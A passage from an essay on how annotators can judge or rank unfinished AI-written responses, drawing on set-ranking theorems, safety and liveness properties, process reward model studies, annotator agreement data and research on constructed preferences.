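- Suppose instead that {2, 5} is at least as good as {4}. Then it is better than {3}. Add 6 to both, and {2, 5, 6} is at least as good as {3, 6}, so {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} is at least as good as {3, 4, 5, 6}. But the larger set has an extra item worse than all the rest, so it must be worse.

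A complete ranking has to accept one of the two suppositions, and both fail.

Ranking sets by their simple averages avoids the impossibility result because it violates monotonicity. If the items in a set are equally likely, {4} averages 4 and beats {2, 5}, which averages 3.5. Adding the item 1 to both sets changes the averages to 2.5 and about 2.67, which reverses the order. Kannai and Peleg also point out that an incomplete ranking can meet both conditions. It puts one set above another when its worst and best items are each at least as good as the other set's and at least one of them is better. Like dominance, this worst-and-best comparison puts X and Y above Z but doesn't rank X against Y. It can also rank pairs that dominance can't, such as an opening that ends at 2 or 9 and one that ends at 1 or 8.

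The theorem doesn't apply to the prefixes of a single prompt, so it supports the partial-ranking view less than it seems to. The proof needs sets that overlap without either containing the other, such as {1, 4} and {1, 2, 5}. The completion sets of two prefixes never overlap this way. If one prefix is the beginning of another, the shorter one's completions include all of the longer one's, and otherwise the two have no completions in common.

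Monotonicity never applies within one tree of texts, because at least one of the sets that the condition mentions is not the completion set of any prefix. The completion sets of any two prefixes are either nested or disjoint. If two sets are disjoint, adding the same new completion to both makes them overlap without either containing the other. If one set is nested inside the other, adding the new completion to the smaller one makes it overlap the original larger one in the same way. *Preference Orders on Families of Sets*, by Maly, Truszczyński and Woltran, points out that the well-known impossibility results assume that the ranking must cover all non-empty subsets, and it studies families of sets that may leave some of those subsets out.

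The theorem becomes relevant again if a rule ranks prefixes by the grades their completions could get instead of by the completions themselves. Suppose annotators grade finished answers from 1 to 6. Two prefixes with no completion in common can both lead to a 1, and across many prompts any combination of grades could turn up. A rule that covers every combination then has to give up completeness or one of the two conditions. The forecast view avoids this problem because it also uses how likely each grade is.

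### Menus and lotteries

The value of a set of possible endings depends on who picks from it. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (Geist and Endriss, 2014) separates the case where a person receives one item without any say in which from the case where the person chooses. Someone who likes tea better than coffee should prefer guaranteed tea to "tea or coffee" in the first case, but may not care in the second. Judging a prefix is like the first case when a language model finishes the text, and is closer to the second in co-writing, where the reader decides how the text continues.

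Two unfinished texts that otherwise have no ranking can be ranked if someone chooses their endings. A co-writer who knows what they want and can write any of the endings will choose the best one for each text. If that ending scores 9 for text X and 6 for text Y, X is better.

If co-writers don't yet know what they will want, they have a reason to keep options open. The economist David Kreps gave the standard account in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). In Kreps's model a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains, and it can be strictly better than each of its parts. The value of a menu is a sum over the tastes the person might turn out to have, where each taste contributes the value of the best item on the menu according to that taste:

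value(M) = Σₛ max u(x, s)

Here s is a possible future taste, x is an item on menu M, and u(x, s) is the value of x under that taste, scaled to reflect how much the taste matters.

Suppose a co-writer drafting the loan answer is equally likely to end up wanting a short verdict or a worked calculation. The kind they turn out to want is worth 8 to them and the other kind 3. An opening that permits only one kind is worth 5.5 on average, while one that permits both is worth 8, because the co-writer can choose the ending once they know which kind they want. This breaks Jeffrey's averaging condition, under which a prefix can't be worth more than its best extension. The co-writer is being sensible, so a failed averaging test is evidence of confusion only if the reader knew that somebody else would choose the ending.

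The menu reading oddly implies that a blank page is at least as good as any opening, because it leaves every ending open. Kreps's model omits the effort of writing, and co-writers probably value a good opening in large part because they no longer have to write it.

### Flaws and merits that are already settled

Some comparisons depend less on the ending because part of the verdict is already fixed. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a way to tell which parts are fixed. It treats a run of a computer program as a sequence of states, and a property as a yes-or-no requirement on the whole sequence. A response is also a sequence, so the definitions apply to it too.

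A safety property, in the technical sense, requires that some bad thing never happens, whether or not that thing is dangerous. If a sequence violates the property, it does so at an identifiable point, and no continuation after that point can repair it. One example is "The response never reveals the user's account number", because once the number is in the text, every completion contains it. Software can check rules like this during a conversation, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system called TemporalGuard that does so for language models.

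A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, and no partial sequence rules it out. "The response recommends a course of action" is an example. Opening B, "It depends on two numbers", makes no recommendation, but that isn't yet a flaw because the next sentence could. Opening A already satisfies the property by telling the user to pay off the loan. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) call a beginning like this a good prefix, meaning that every continuation satisfies the property.

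Other merits have no good prefix, meaning no beginning that guarantees them. A response that has answered every question it raised could still raise another in its next sentence. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) proves that a monitor can't track a liveness property of this kind, because no beginning settles whether it holds. A finished response can be judged at its last token. A length limit can settle some merits sooner, since a response with five words left may no longer have room for a recommendation.

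Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. In "Recommend something without revealing the account number", the safety property is not revealing the number and the liveness property is recommending something. An annotator reading a prefix can be certain of a breach if the number has appeared, but can't fault the prefix for not having recommended anything yet. The theory covers only yes-or-no requirements, but much of what readers care about, such as clarity, comes in degrees.

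A settled flaw lowers the best score a prefix can still reach, but it doesn't establish dominance, because a clean prefix could go on to reveal the account number too. Under the worst-and-best comparison, a clean prefix ranks above a flawed one if its worst completion is no worse than the flawed one's. A settled merit can likewise raise a prefix's worst score, provided it counts for something whatever follows. Annotators can make these comparisons without guessing who will finish the text.

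False statements that the writer later corrects are a harder case. Suppose a response tells the user that the interest on a loan is tax-deductible when it isn't, then corrects itself two sentences later. If a response must never state a falsehood, this one failed as soon as it made the false claim. If it must only correct any falsehood it states, an annotator who stopped reading at that claim could not yet call it a failure. The stricter requirement suits a user who reads the words as they appear and may act on them immediately. The more lenient one suits a user who sees only the finished answer. It also suits a long piece of reasoning in which the writer tries out ideas and discards them.

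Where the text is cut off also matters. A response cut off after "The interest is tax-deductible" seems to make a false claim, but the sentence could continue "only if you meet certain conditions", and then the response would never have made that claim.

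## The view that a text can be judged as it stands

Readers form opinions of a text as they read it. Someone who reads "The interest on your loan is tax-deductible" can check the tax rules and find that it is false without knowing what comes next. They can also tell whether the answer so far is rude, confusing or about the wrong kind of loan. On the direct-judgment view, a prefix preference is a comparison of judgments like these, so it depends only on the words written so far.

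Annotators who judge an unfinished text as it stands don't need to know who will finish it, and they can agree even if they expect different endings. This approach also fits how people use chatbots, which usually display a response while the model is still writing it. On this view, a false claim counts against the unfinished text even if later text could correct it.

If people can judge unfinished text directly, those who share a standard should mostly agree. Mathematics is a good place to test this because its standard is unusually clear.

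### Labelling the steps of a solution

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of AI-written solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Under the labelling instructions, a step is neutral if it is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to check, positive if it also makes progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise.

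A labeler can often spot a wrong calculation from the words so far, but whether a step makes progress depends on where the solution lies, and the labelers knew each problem's final answer. The neutral label is also less clear than the instructions suggest. They describe a neutral step as one with nothing wrong with it, but elsewhere in the paper Lightman and colleagues describe the label as one for ambiguous cases, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid.

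The ambiguity mattered little for their purpose. They trained a reward model on the labels and used it to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of problems when they counted neutral steps as positive, and for 77.4% when they counted them as negative.

A solution can stall even if each step is reasonable. In an early phase of the project, labelers rated several candidates for the next step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable individually but made little progress towards an answer.

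In the later phase, which produced most of the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues wanted a fair comparison with reward models trained only on whether the final answer was right. Both kinds of training data then show that a flawed solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only its location. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give another reason to stop there, which is that people can reasonably disagree about whether the steps after a mistake are correct. If a solution finds that x is 2 when it should be 3, for example, the algebra that follows may be valid but still use the wrong number.

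*ProcessBench* also shows how often experts agree about where a solution first goes wrong. Three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the earliest error in each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution if no three gave the same answer, which happened about 30% of the time. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the original three had all agreed on 67% for grade-school problems and 48% for the hardest problems. For flawless solutions, the figures were 96% and 80%. If we include the discarded solutions, the original three agreed on a little under half of all solutions.

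This is far more agreement than guessing would produce, since a typical solution has five to nine steps. But it is modest for experts who applied a shared standard and had reference solutions. Zheng and colleagues provided these solutions because annotators had become hesitant when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, even though they only had to check someone else's steps. Even in mathematics, then, people find it easier to judge a step when they know how a good solution continues.

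### "Correct so far" and "likely to end correct"

A developer can also label steps without human annotators. A language model finishes the solution several times from each step, and the label depends on how often it reaches the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, but this method instead estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer. That chance also depends on the model that writes the completions.

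They trained reward models on step labels from people, from a language model that judged each step, and from eight completions per step. They then tested each reward model on finding the first error in the *ProcessBench* solutions and on choosing the best of eight answers to a problem. They scored the first task with an F1 score that combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Correct answer chosen from eight |
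|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The order reverses between the two tasks. The model trained on human labels was best at finding errors, although it had fewer labels to train on, and worst at choosing answers. The difference in choosing answers is only one percentage point, and all three models did slightly worse than taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. The gap in finding errors is much larger, partly because *ProcessBench* uses the same kind of verdict that the human labels record. Still, those labels came from a single set of problems, and the model trained on them also did best on harder problems from other sources.

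The reversal occurs partly because a solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps. In *ProcessBench*, at least one step was wrong in 3.5% of solutions with right answers to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those with right answers to the hardest problems. A reward model that rejects such solutions is right about the errors, but it gets no credit when only the final answer is scored.

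The two kinds of score also combine differently. Suppose a solution has three steps, and each has a 90% chance of being correct if the steps before it are. The chance that the whole solution is correct is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Now suppose instead that after each step the chance of a correct ending is 80%. Multiplying these figures gives 51%, which is meaningless because each figure already covers the rest of the solution. The right figure is the latest one, 80%. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in tests, where the last score worked best for models trained on completions, while the product or the minimum worked better for models trained on labels from people or the language-model judge.

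Multiplying step scores favors shorter prefixes. If a reward model gives every step a 95% probability of being correct, a two-step prefix scores 0.90 and a ten-step prefix scores 0.60, merely because the longer prefix has more steps that could be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping only the solutions for which the language-model judge and the completions put the first error in the same place, which was about 40% of them. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since eight completions give only a rough estimate, but the two questions clearly often have different answers. A reward model trained on this 40% found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

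The two questions are easiest to tell apart when a sensible step leads nowhere. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses AI-written labels for several subjects, and its labelling rules count such a step as good if it was a logical thing to try. Under the instructions for PRM800K, the step can't get a positive label because it makes no progress. Both rules are workable, but only the *VersaPRM* rule makes the label independent of the outcome.

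### Sentences and spans in open-ended answers

Outside mathematics, how well people agree about part of an answer depends on what they are judging. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers to real patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by language models. Three physicians rated each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated the risks. Sometimes they rated the whole answer, and sometimes individual sentences that the researchers had highlighted. The table gives their agreement on a kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The sentence ratings have two figures because the researchers scored them in two ways.

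| What the physicians judged | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 and 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 and 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.27 and 0.43 |

A single sentence is often enough to judge whether a medical claim is true, which is probably why narrowing the question helped with correctness. A sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Risk warnings are hard to judge in either a single sentence or a whole answer because the physicians had to notice what was missing. A prefix would make this harder, since the missing warning might be in the next sentence.

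Physicians also rated the doctors' answers, which were shorter than the models', as more correct when they judged individual sentences. The average was 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for whole answers. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers had confused length and polish with accuracy. If so, rating sentences was fairer. But the physicians could see the full answer in both conditions, so the study doesn't show how they would have rated an unfinished one.

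*PRO-Step* (2026) found a similar split for systems that search documents before answering a question. One AI model labelled the steps, and its labels matched the researchers' own 84% of the time on 50 examples. In a separate check by other AI models, agreement (kappa) was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for whether a reasoning step added useful new information.

People agree even less when they choose which parts to judge. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked four annotators to highlight what they liked and disliked in long answers about documents, and to choose the better of two answers. On the 100 items all four annotated, kappa was 0.47 for the choice between answers and negligible for the exact highlights. The researchers point out that annotators didn't have to mark every good and bad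 passage, so one might agree with another's highlight without having made it. That is plausible, but someone would need to test it by showing annotators each other's marks. In translation, where the standard is clearer, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared the errors people marked in separate rounds. The F1 score for overlapping marks was 0.45, and agreement was higher on major errors than on minor ones.

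One annotator's highlights can evidently help to improve an answer even if other annotators would have highlighted different passages. CH-Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, and trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. On a chess-style rating scale based on human comparisons, the resulting model scored 1634, while a model trained on the annotators' choices between whole answers scored 1465. That gap implies that the first model would win about 73% of comparisons with the second, although the margin of error runs from almost no advantage to a much larger one.

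### Where a response becomes harmful

Some safety systems check a response as the model writes it and stop it if it turns harmful. To test them, developers need to know where the harm begins. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark that divides responses into sentences and labels each growing prefix, and people verify the labels. In some test cases, a long, harmless introduction leads to harmful instructions. For example, an account of how locks work might come before advice on breaking into a neighbour's house. A system that judges the text as it stands should let the introduction through and stop the response when the advice begins.

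*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) combines this approach with forecasting. To label the training data, a model continues each prefix several times, and the method checks how often the result is unsafe. This check alone would flag the account of locks if burglary advice usually followed it. So a second model, instructed not to predict what comes next, judges the flagged prefix only on the words it contains. The prefix counts as unsafe only if both checks find it unsafe.

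*Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead treats the task purely as forecasting and gives every prefix a risk score. A developer might reasonably want this even if the point where harm begins is well defined, because a system that waits for the first harmful sentence has already let the user read it.

### Rating a text while it grows

Labels like these record judgments made at chosen stopping points. Javorský, Macháček and Bojar (2022), in *Continuous Rating as Reliable Human Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation*, collected ratings while the text was still arriving. They showed 32 native Czech speakers German videos and audio recordings, with Czech subtitles that a computer produced as the speech went on. The viewers rated the subtitles by pressing one of four buttons, from 0 ("I do not understand at all") to 3 ("good"). The researchers suggested a click every five to ten seconds, or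 whenever the viewer's opinion changed.

Afterwards the viewers answered factual questions, about one for every 30 seconds of speech. For each question, Javorský and colleagues took the button the viewer had pressed most often while the speaker was giving the answer. They checked whether these ratings were related to whether the viewer answered correctly.

The ratings were related to correct answers for the 14 viewers with intermediate or better German and for the ten beginners. When the most proficient viewers understood a passage, they usually rated it 2 or 3 and almost never 0. For the eight viewers who knew no German, the ratings had no detectable relation to correct answers. Javorský and colleagues conclude that these eight were rating how easy the subtitles were to read and how much they flickered.

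All the viewers could rate the subtitles as they watched, but their ratings tracked understanding only if they could check the subtitles against the speech. A reader of a chatbot's answer about loans is often in the same position as the viewers who knew no German. They can tell whether the answer reads smoothly, but often not whether it is right, because they asked the question without knowing the answer. The result for the better German speakers also calls for some caution, because they learned some of the answers from the speech itself. A clear, simple passage could produce both good subtitles and an easy question.

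A 2023 evaluation campaign for speech translation used the same method on English talks with German translations. The raters, native German speakers fluent in English, listened to each talk as the translation grew. *Evaluating the IWSLT2023 Speech Translation Tasks* (Sperber, Bojar and colleagues, 2024) reports that their ratings correlated well with scores from professional translators, who had rated finished segments of the text from 0 to 100. *MT Metrics Correlate with Human Ratings of Simultaneous Speech Translation* (Macháček, Bojar and Dabre) reports that continuous ratings from the 2022 campaign also correlated well with automatic measures designed for finished translations.

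These correlations compare whole translation systems. They suggest that systems whose output people like as it arrives also tend to produce finished output that people like. They don't show that a rating given halfway through one talk predicts the final rating for that talk.

Sperber and colleagues also had to deal with software that sometimes divided a translation in the wrong place. In one example, a German sentence seemed to lack its main verb, which was at the end of the previous segment. The researchers showed translators the neighbouring segments as well, so that the translators wouldn't penalise a sentence for a fault the cut had created. An annotator judging a real prefix, however, can't see the segment that comes next.

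### When later words change earlier ones

Models often notice a mistake and retract it, and mathematics has workable rules for judging such text directly. Under the labelling rules in *Beyond the First Error* (2025), a step that builds on an earlier error is also wrong, while one that corrects the error or makes a sound fresh start is right. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) proposes removing whatever the writer has retracted and judging the reasoning that remains. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) counts a completion as a failure for a bad step if it reaches the right answer only by fixing that step, so that the later correction doesn't count in the step's favour.

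All three approaches still treat the original step as wrong. The same reasoning applies to the loan. If a response says that the interest is tax-deductible and then takes it back, the first sentence is still false. The prefix that ended there gave the user bad information and the longer text doesn't, but these judgments don't conflict because they are about two different texts.

Readers can also benefit from seeing text early, even if it changes later. The subtitle study compared subtitles that showed the system's first guess and then revised it with subtitles that were delayed until the translation was settled. Viewers with intermediate or better German answered 58% of the questions correctly with the revised subtitles and 49% with the delayed ones. For the other viewers, the difference was too small to be reliable.

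Irony is a harder case. Suppose a response begins "Definitely keep the loan for all thirty years." An annotator who stops there would call this bad advice. The next sentence, "Your bank's shareholders need a new yacht," shows that the response was recommending the opposite from the start. The annotator misunderstood the first sentence, rather than correctly judging advice that the writer later withdrew. Even to judge a text as it stands, a reader must interpret it, and the right interpretation can depend on words that haven't appeared yet.

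A defender of this view can say that the annotator judged how the sentence reads at that point. That judgment still holds, because most people who saw only the first sentence would take it as advice to keep the loan. The judgment is useful if users read the response as it appears, but much less useful for predicting what they will think of the finished answer.

A slow opening raises a different problem. A response might begin with three sentences about a neighbour who paid off a loan early and then lost their job. An annotator could fairly call this slow and off the point. But the response might then use the neighbour's empty savings account to explain why the user should keep an emergency fund, and the story would become its best argument. The annotator would have understood every word and got no facts wrong, but could not have seen the story's purpose. This is also why relevance is so hard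 to judge one sentence at a time.

### Verdicts on parts and verdicts on wholes

The best reply to these cases is that a judgment about part of a text can be right even if the judgments about the parts don't add up to the judgment about the whole. The philosopher G. E. Moore defended a general version of this idea in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and that a part has the same value in every whole it belongs to. So the story about the neighbour can be dull in itself and still belong to an excellent answer.

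This reply defends the verdict but leaves a developer without a link between it and preferences over whole texts, and coherence requires such a link. Sometimes a simple rule supplies it. For example, a mathematical solution without retractions is correct if every step is correct. When Bologna and colleagues turned sentence ratings into a verdict on the whole answer, they counted the answer as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, and as communicating risks if any sentence mentioned a risk.

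Even rules like these can miss problems that arise between parts of a text. Bologna and colleagues warn that an error may lie between sentences, as with dosages. Two sentences might each recommend a safe dose of a medicine, but the doses might be dangerous together. CH-Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about improving an answer one passage at a time. A half-revised answer may be worse than the original because its parts no longer match in style or goals.

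Direct verdicts also don't produce a ranking by themselves. Many openings are true, clear and polite, so labels such as "correct" leave them tied. Other pairs have conflicting merits, as in the loan answer, where opening A is more direct but opening B is a full sentence. An annotator can see both merits without guessing how the answer continues, but must still decide how much each one matters. Two annotators who agree on every verdict could therefore choose different openings.

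No published study seems to have asked people to rank prefixes of open-ended responses and then rank their completions, though one may exist outside the research on annotation and reward models. The labelers of PRM800K knew the final answers, the experts for *ProcessBench* had reference solutions, and the physicians could read to the end. The subtitle viewers did see the text as it grew, but they rated one translation at a time instead of comparing two.

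## The view that the question creates the preference

On the constructed-preference view, annotators usually have no preference between two half-written answers until someone asks for one. They form it while responding, so a different question about the same two half-written answers could produce the opposite preference.

The evidence for this view began with gambling, where psychologists could check people's answers to one question against their answers to another.

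### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the safe bet was worth $3.95 and the long shot $3.94.

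The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet was rare, and 83% of the students never did it.

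Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, but not far enough. A bet that could win $16 would therefore get a high price. On average, students priced the long shots $3.56 above what they were worth and the safe bets 7 cents below. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, and the chance of winning seems to matter more.

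Careless answers can't explain the pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which students had a true favourite in each pair but sometimes misreported it, with any error rates and any split between true favourites. To fit the results, the share of cases where the safe bet was the true favourite and the share where the long shot was would have to multiply to 0.295, but two shares that add up to 1 can't multiply to more than 0.25.

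In a later experiment, 14 students played for real money and answered every question three times. One of them chose the safe bet all three times, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550 points and the safe bet at 400 points each time. The student consistently favoured the safe bet when choosing and the long shot when pricing. The researchers interviewed 11 students who had reversed in this way. They showed the more stubborn ones how a trader could use their answers to take points from them indefinitely, but two still refused to change any of their answers.

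In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic explains that these answers violate procedure invariance, the part of the invariance principle that covers different methods of asking. A pan balance and a sliding scale give the same result about which of two objects is heavier, but people often choose one bet and put a higher price on the other. Slovic and other researchers proposed that a feature counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer, so money counts for more when people name a price. When they replaced cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of these reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

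A constructed preference still responds to something in the options. Non-attitudes are a more extreme case, in which people with no opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described them in 1964. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, he found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. An annotator who picks opening A after noticing its directness and opening B after noticing its caution is constructing preferences, while one who picks an opening just to get to the next screen has a non-attitude.

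### Why unfinished text is a likely case

Slovic expects people to construct preferences when a decision is complex and unfamiliar, such as putting a cash value on cleaner air. In one study, 41% of people chose an improvement in air quality over a better computer but gave the computer the higher cash value. Comparing half-written answers is also unfamiliar. Readers often abandon a text partway through, but they rarely have to say which of two beginnings is better.

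The question also has several readings, and each draws attention to something different, such as the missing numbers in B or the broken sentence in A. A reversal would be a sign that the question created the preference only if the meaning stayed the same, for example if annotators chose A as the better-written opening but gave B a higher score for writing.

Annotators may also settle on different readings without knowing it. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each could answer consistently for months. "Better so far" is at least as open to interpretation.

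### Four kinds of annotation response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four kinds. The scores below come from people who rated the same chatbot reply twice on a scale that goes up to 100.

| Kind of response | What produces it | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference | 89 and 15 for an accurate explanation of a hobby's rules | Remove it or give it less weight |
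| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference on the spot | 87 and 54 for a noncommittal reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The task is confusing or the annotator is careless | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, which may not be fully settled | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement | Use it for training |

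They propose four consistency checks: repeating an item later, rewording it without changing its meaning, swapping the order of the options, and comparing an annotator's answers to several items that involve the same value. None of these checks would identify the annotators who disagree about what "helpful" means, because each of these annotators is consistent.

They applied some of the checks to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful requests to a chatbot are. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the same annotator scored two similar items at least 15 points apart. By that measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

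These figures probably overstate the instability, because similar items can deserve different scores. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved identical replies, and 44 of those also came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. They based this partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, which helps explain why they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting or similar small talk as a non-attitude.

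The rewording test gives better evidence. PluriHarms contains three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, and about 17% of annotators' ratings of these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words.

Averages can hide such changes. For a pair of questions about security research, 22% of annotators moved by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48 and 49 because people moved in both directions. For the reactor pair, the average fell from 80 to 65. Adding annotators would even out the first kind of instability but not the second, where the wording pushed people towards a lower rating.

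### What happened when inconsistent annotators were removed

To find out whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a score for each annotator. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and kept the cases in which an annotator had rated at least five requests on a theme. They then calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings

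Variance measures how spread out the ratings are. If an annotator's privacy ratings have a variance of 300 and random sets of their ratings have an average variance of 600, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings within a theme are as scattered as ratings picked at random. Dividing by the annotator's own average variance adjusts for some people using more of the scale than others.

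The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and labelled each request harmful or not by majority vote, with 50 as the cutoff. They report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the label for 18.6% of requests. In their detailed results, 17 labels flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did.

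Requests on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, which weakens the measure. Two requests about a school's student records, for instance, had average ratings of 28 and 51. An annotator who distinguishes mild requests from serious ones will tend to have a higher ratio than one who rates everything on the theme as very harmful. That could be why the annotators with low ratios seemed stricter. So the 18.6% figure shows that the choice of annotators can change the labels, but it doesn't show that the excluded annotators lacked preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing those annotators would produce a better reward model.

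### How stable are preferences over finished answers?

An October 2026 study, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, offers a baseline for judging how stable prefix preferences are. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

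| First answer | Same response preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

This test is very small. Even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 78%, and the range should be wider because the comparisons come from only ten people. The gap between "much better" and "slightly better" could also be due to chance.

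Still, 68% is well above the roughly 41% of the time that people would agree with themselves if they answered at random and about 18% of their answers were ties, as in the full study. Participants had preferred one response in all 75 comparisons the first time, so a later answer of "about the same" counted as a change.

Changing the format of the question also changes people's answers about finished text. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses, scoring each response from 1 to 5 at one time and choosing between the two at another. Their scores and choices agreed 60% of the time. Two students choosing between the same responses agreed 59% of the time, so changing the format seems to affect an answer about as much as changing the annotator.

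Only about 12% of the comparisons across formats were outright reversals. In the other mismatches, one format gave a preference and the other gave a tie. A five-point scale produces many ties, since a student may give two responses a 4 and still like one slightly more. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that scoring and choosing may measure different things. That may be right, but some students might also have changed their answers if they had done the same task twice.

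### Changing how people compare unfinished behaviour

The experiments closest to a prefix comparison use short segments of behaviour in a simple video game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. The player loses a point for each move, gains a point for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching the destination. The participants then compared pairs of short paths that started in the same place.

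The researchers wanted to know whether they could change what people based these comparisons on without changing the rules of the game. A path that collects coins but doesn't lead toward the destination has a good partial return, while a path that heads straight for the destination has low regret, even if it hasn't earned anything yet.

The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards judging paths by partial return or by regret. The first was to display one of these measures for each path during the comparison, without telling people to use it. The second was to train people to calculate one of the measures and choose by it. The third was to change only the question. A control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

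The table shows whether people's choices fitted the intended measure better than the control group's choices did.

| Change | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the measure | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then comparing paths in the same game | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then comparing paths in a new game | 10 | Significant | No clear effect |
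| Rewording the question | 9 | Significant but small | Not significant |

Training people to use regret did not transfer to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired from calculating regret and then learning a second game. Those trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group's choices already fitted regret fairly well. An earlier grid-world study had also found that regret described people's choices better than partial return did.

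A follow-up shows how hard it is to predict the effect of a question. The researchers added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could lead to a bad outcome. One group of ten saw "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which should have made them think about where each path ended up. The question had no significant effect in that direction, but it unintentionally made people's choices fit regret better.

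The groups were small, and the statistical tests treated each comparison as a separate observation even though each person made dozens of them. The evidence that wording has an effect is therefore weaker than the evidence that displaying a measure or training people does. The experiments also used a known scoring system that everyone had learned. Annotators who read two openings of a loan answer have no such system to rely on, so the wording could affect them more, though the experiments can't show whether it does.

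### An unstable choice can still carry a preference

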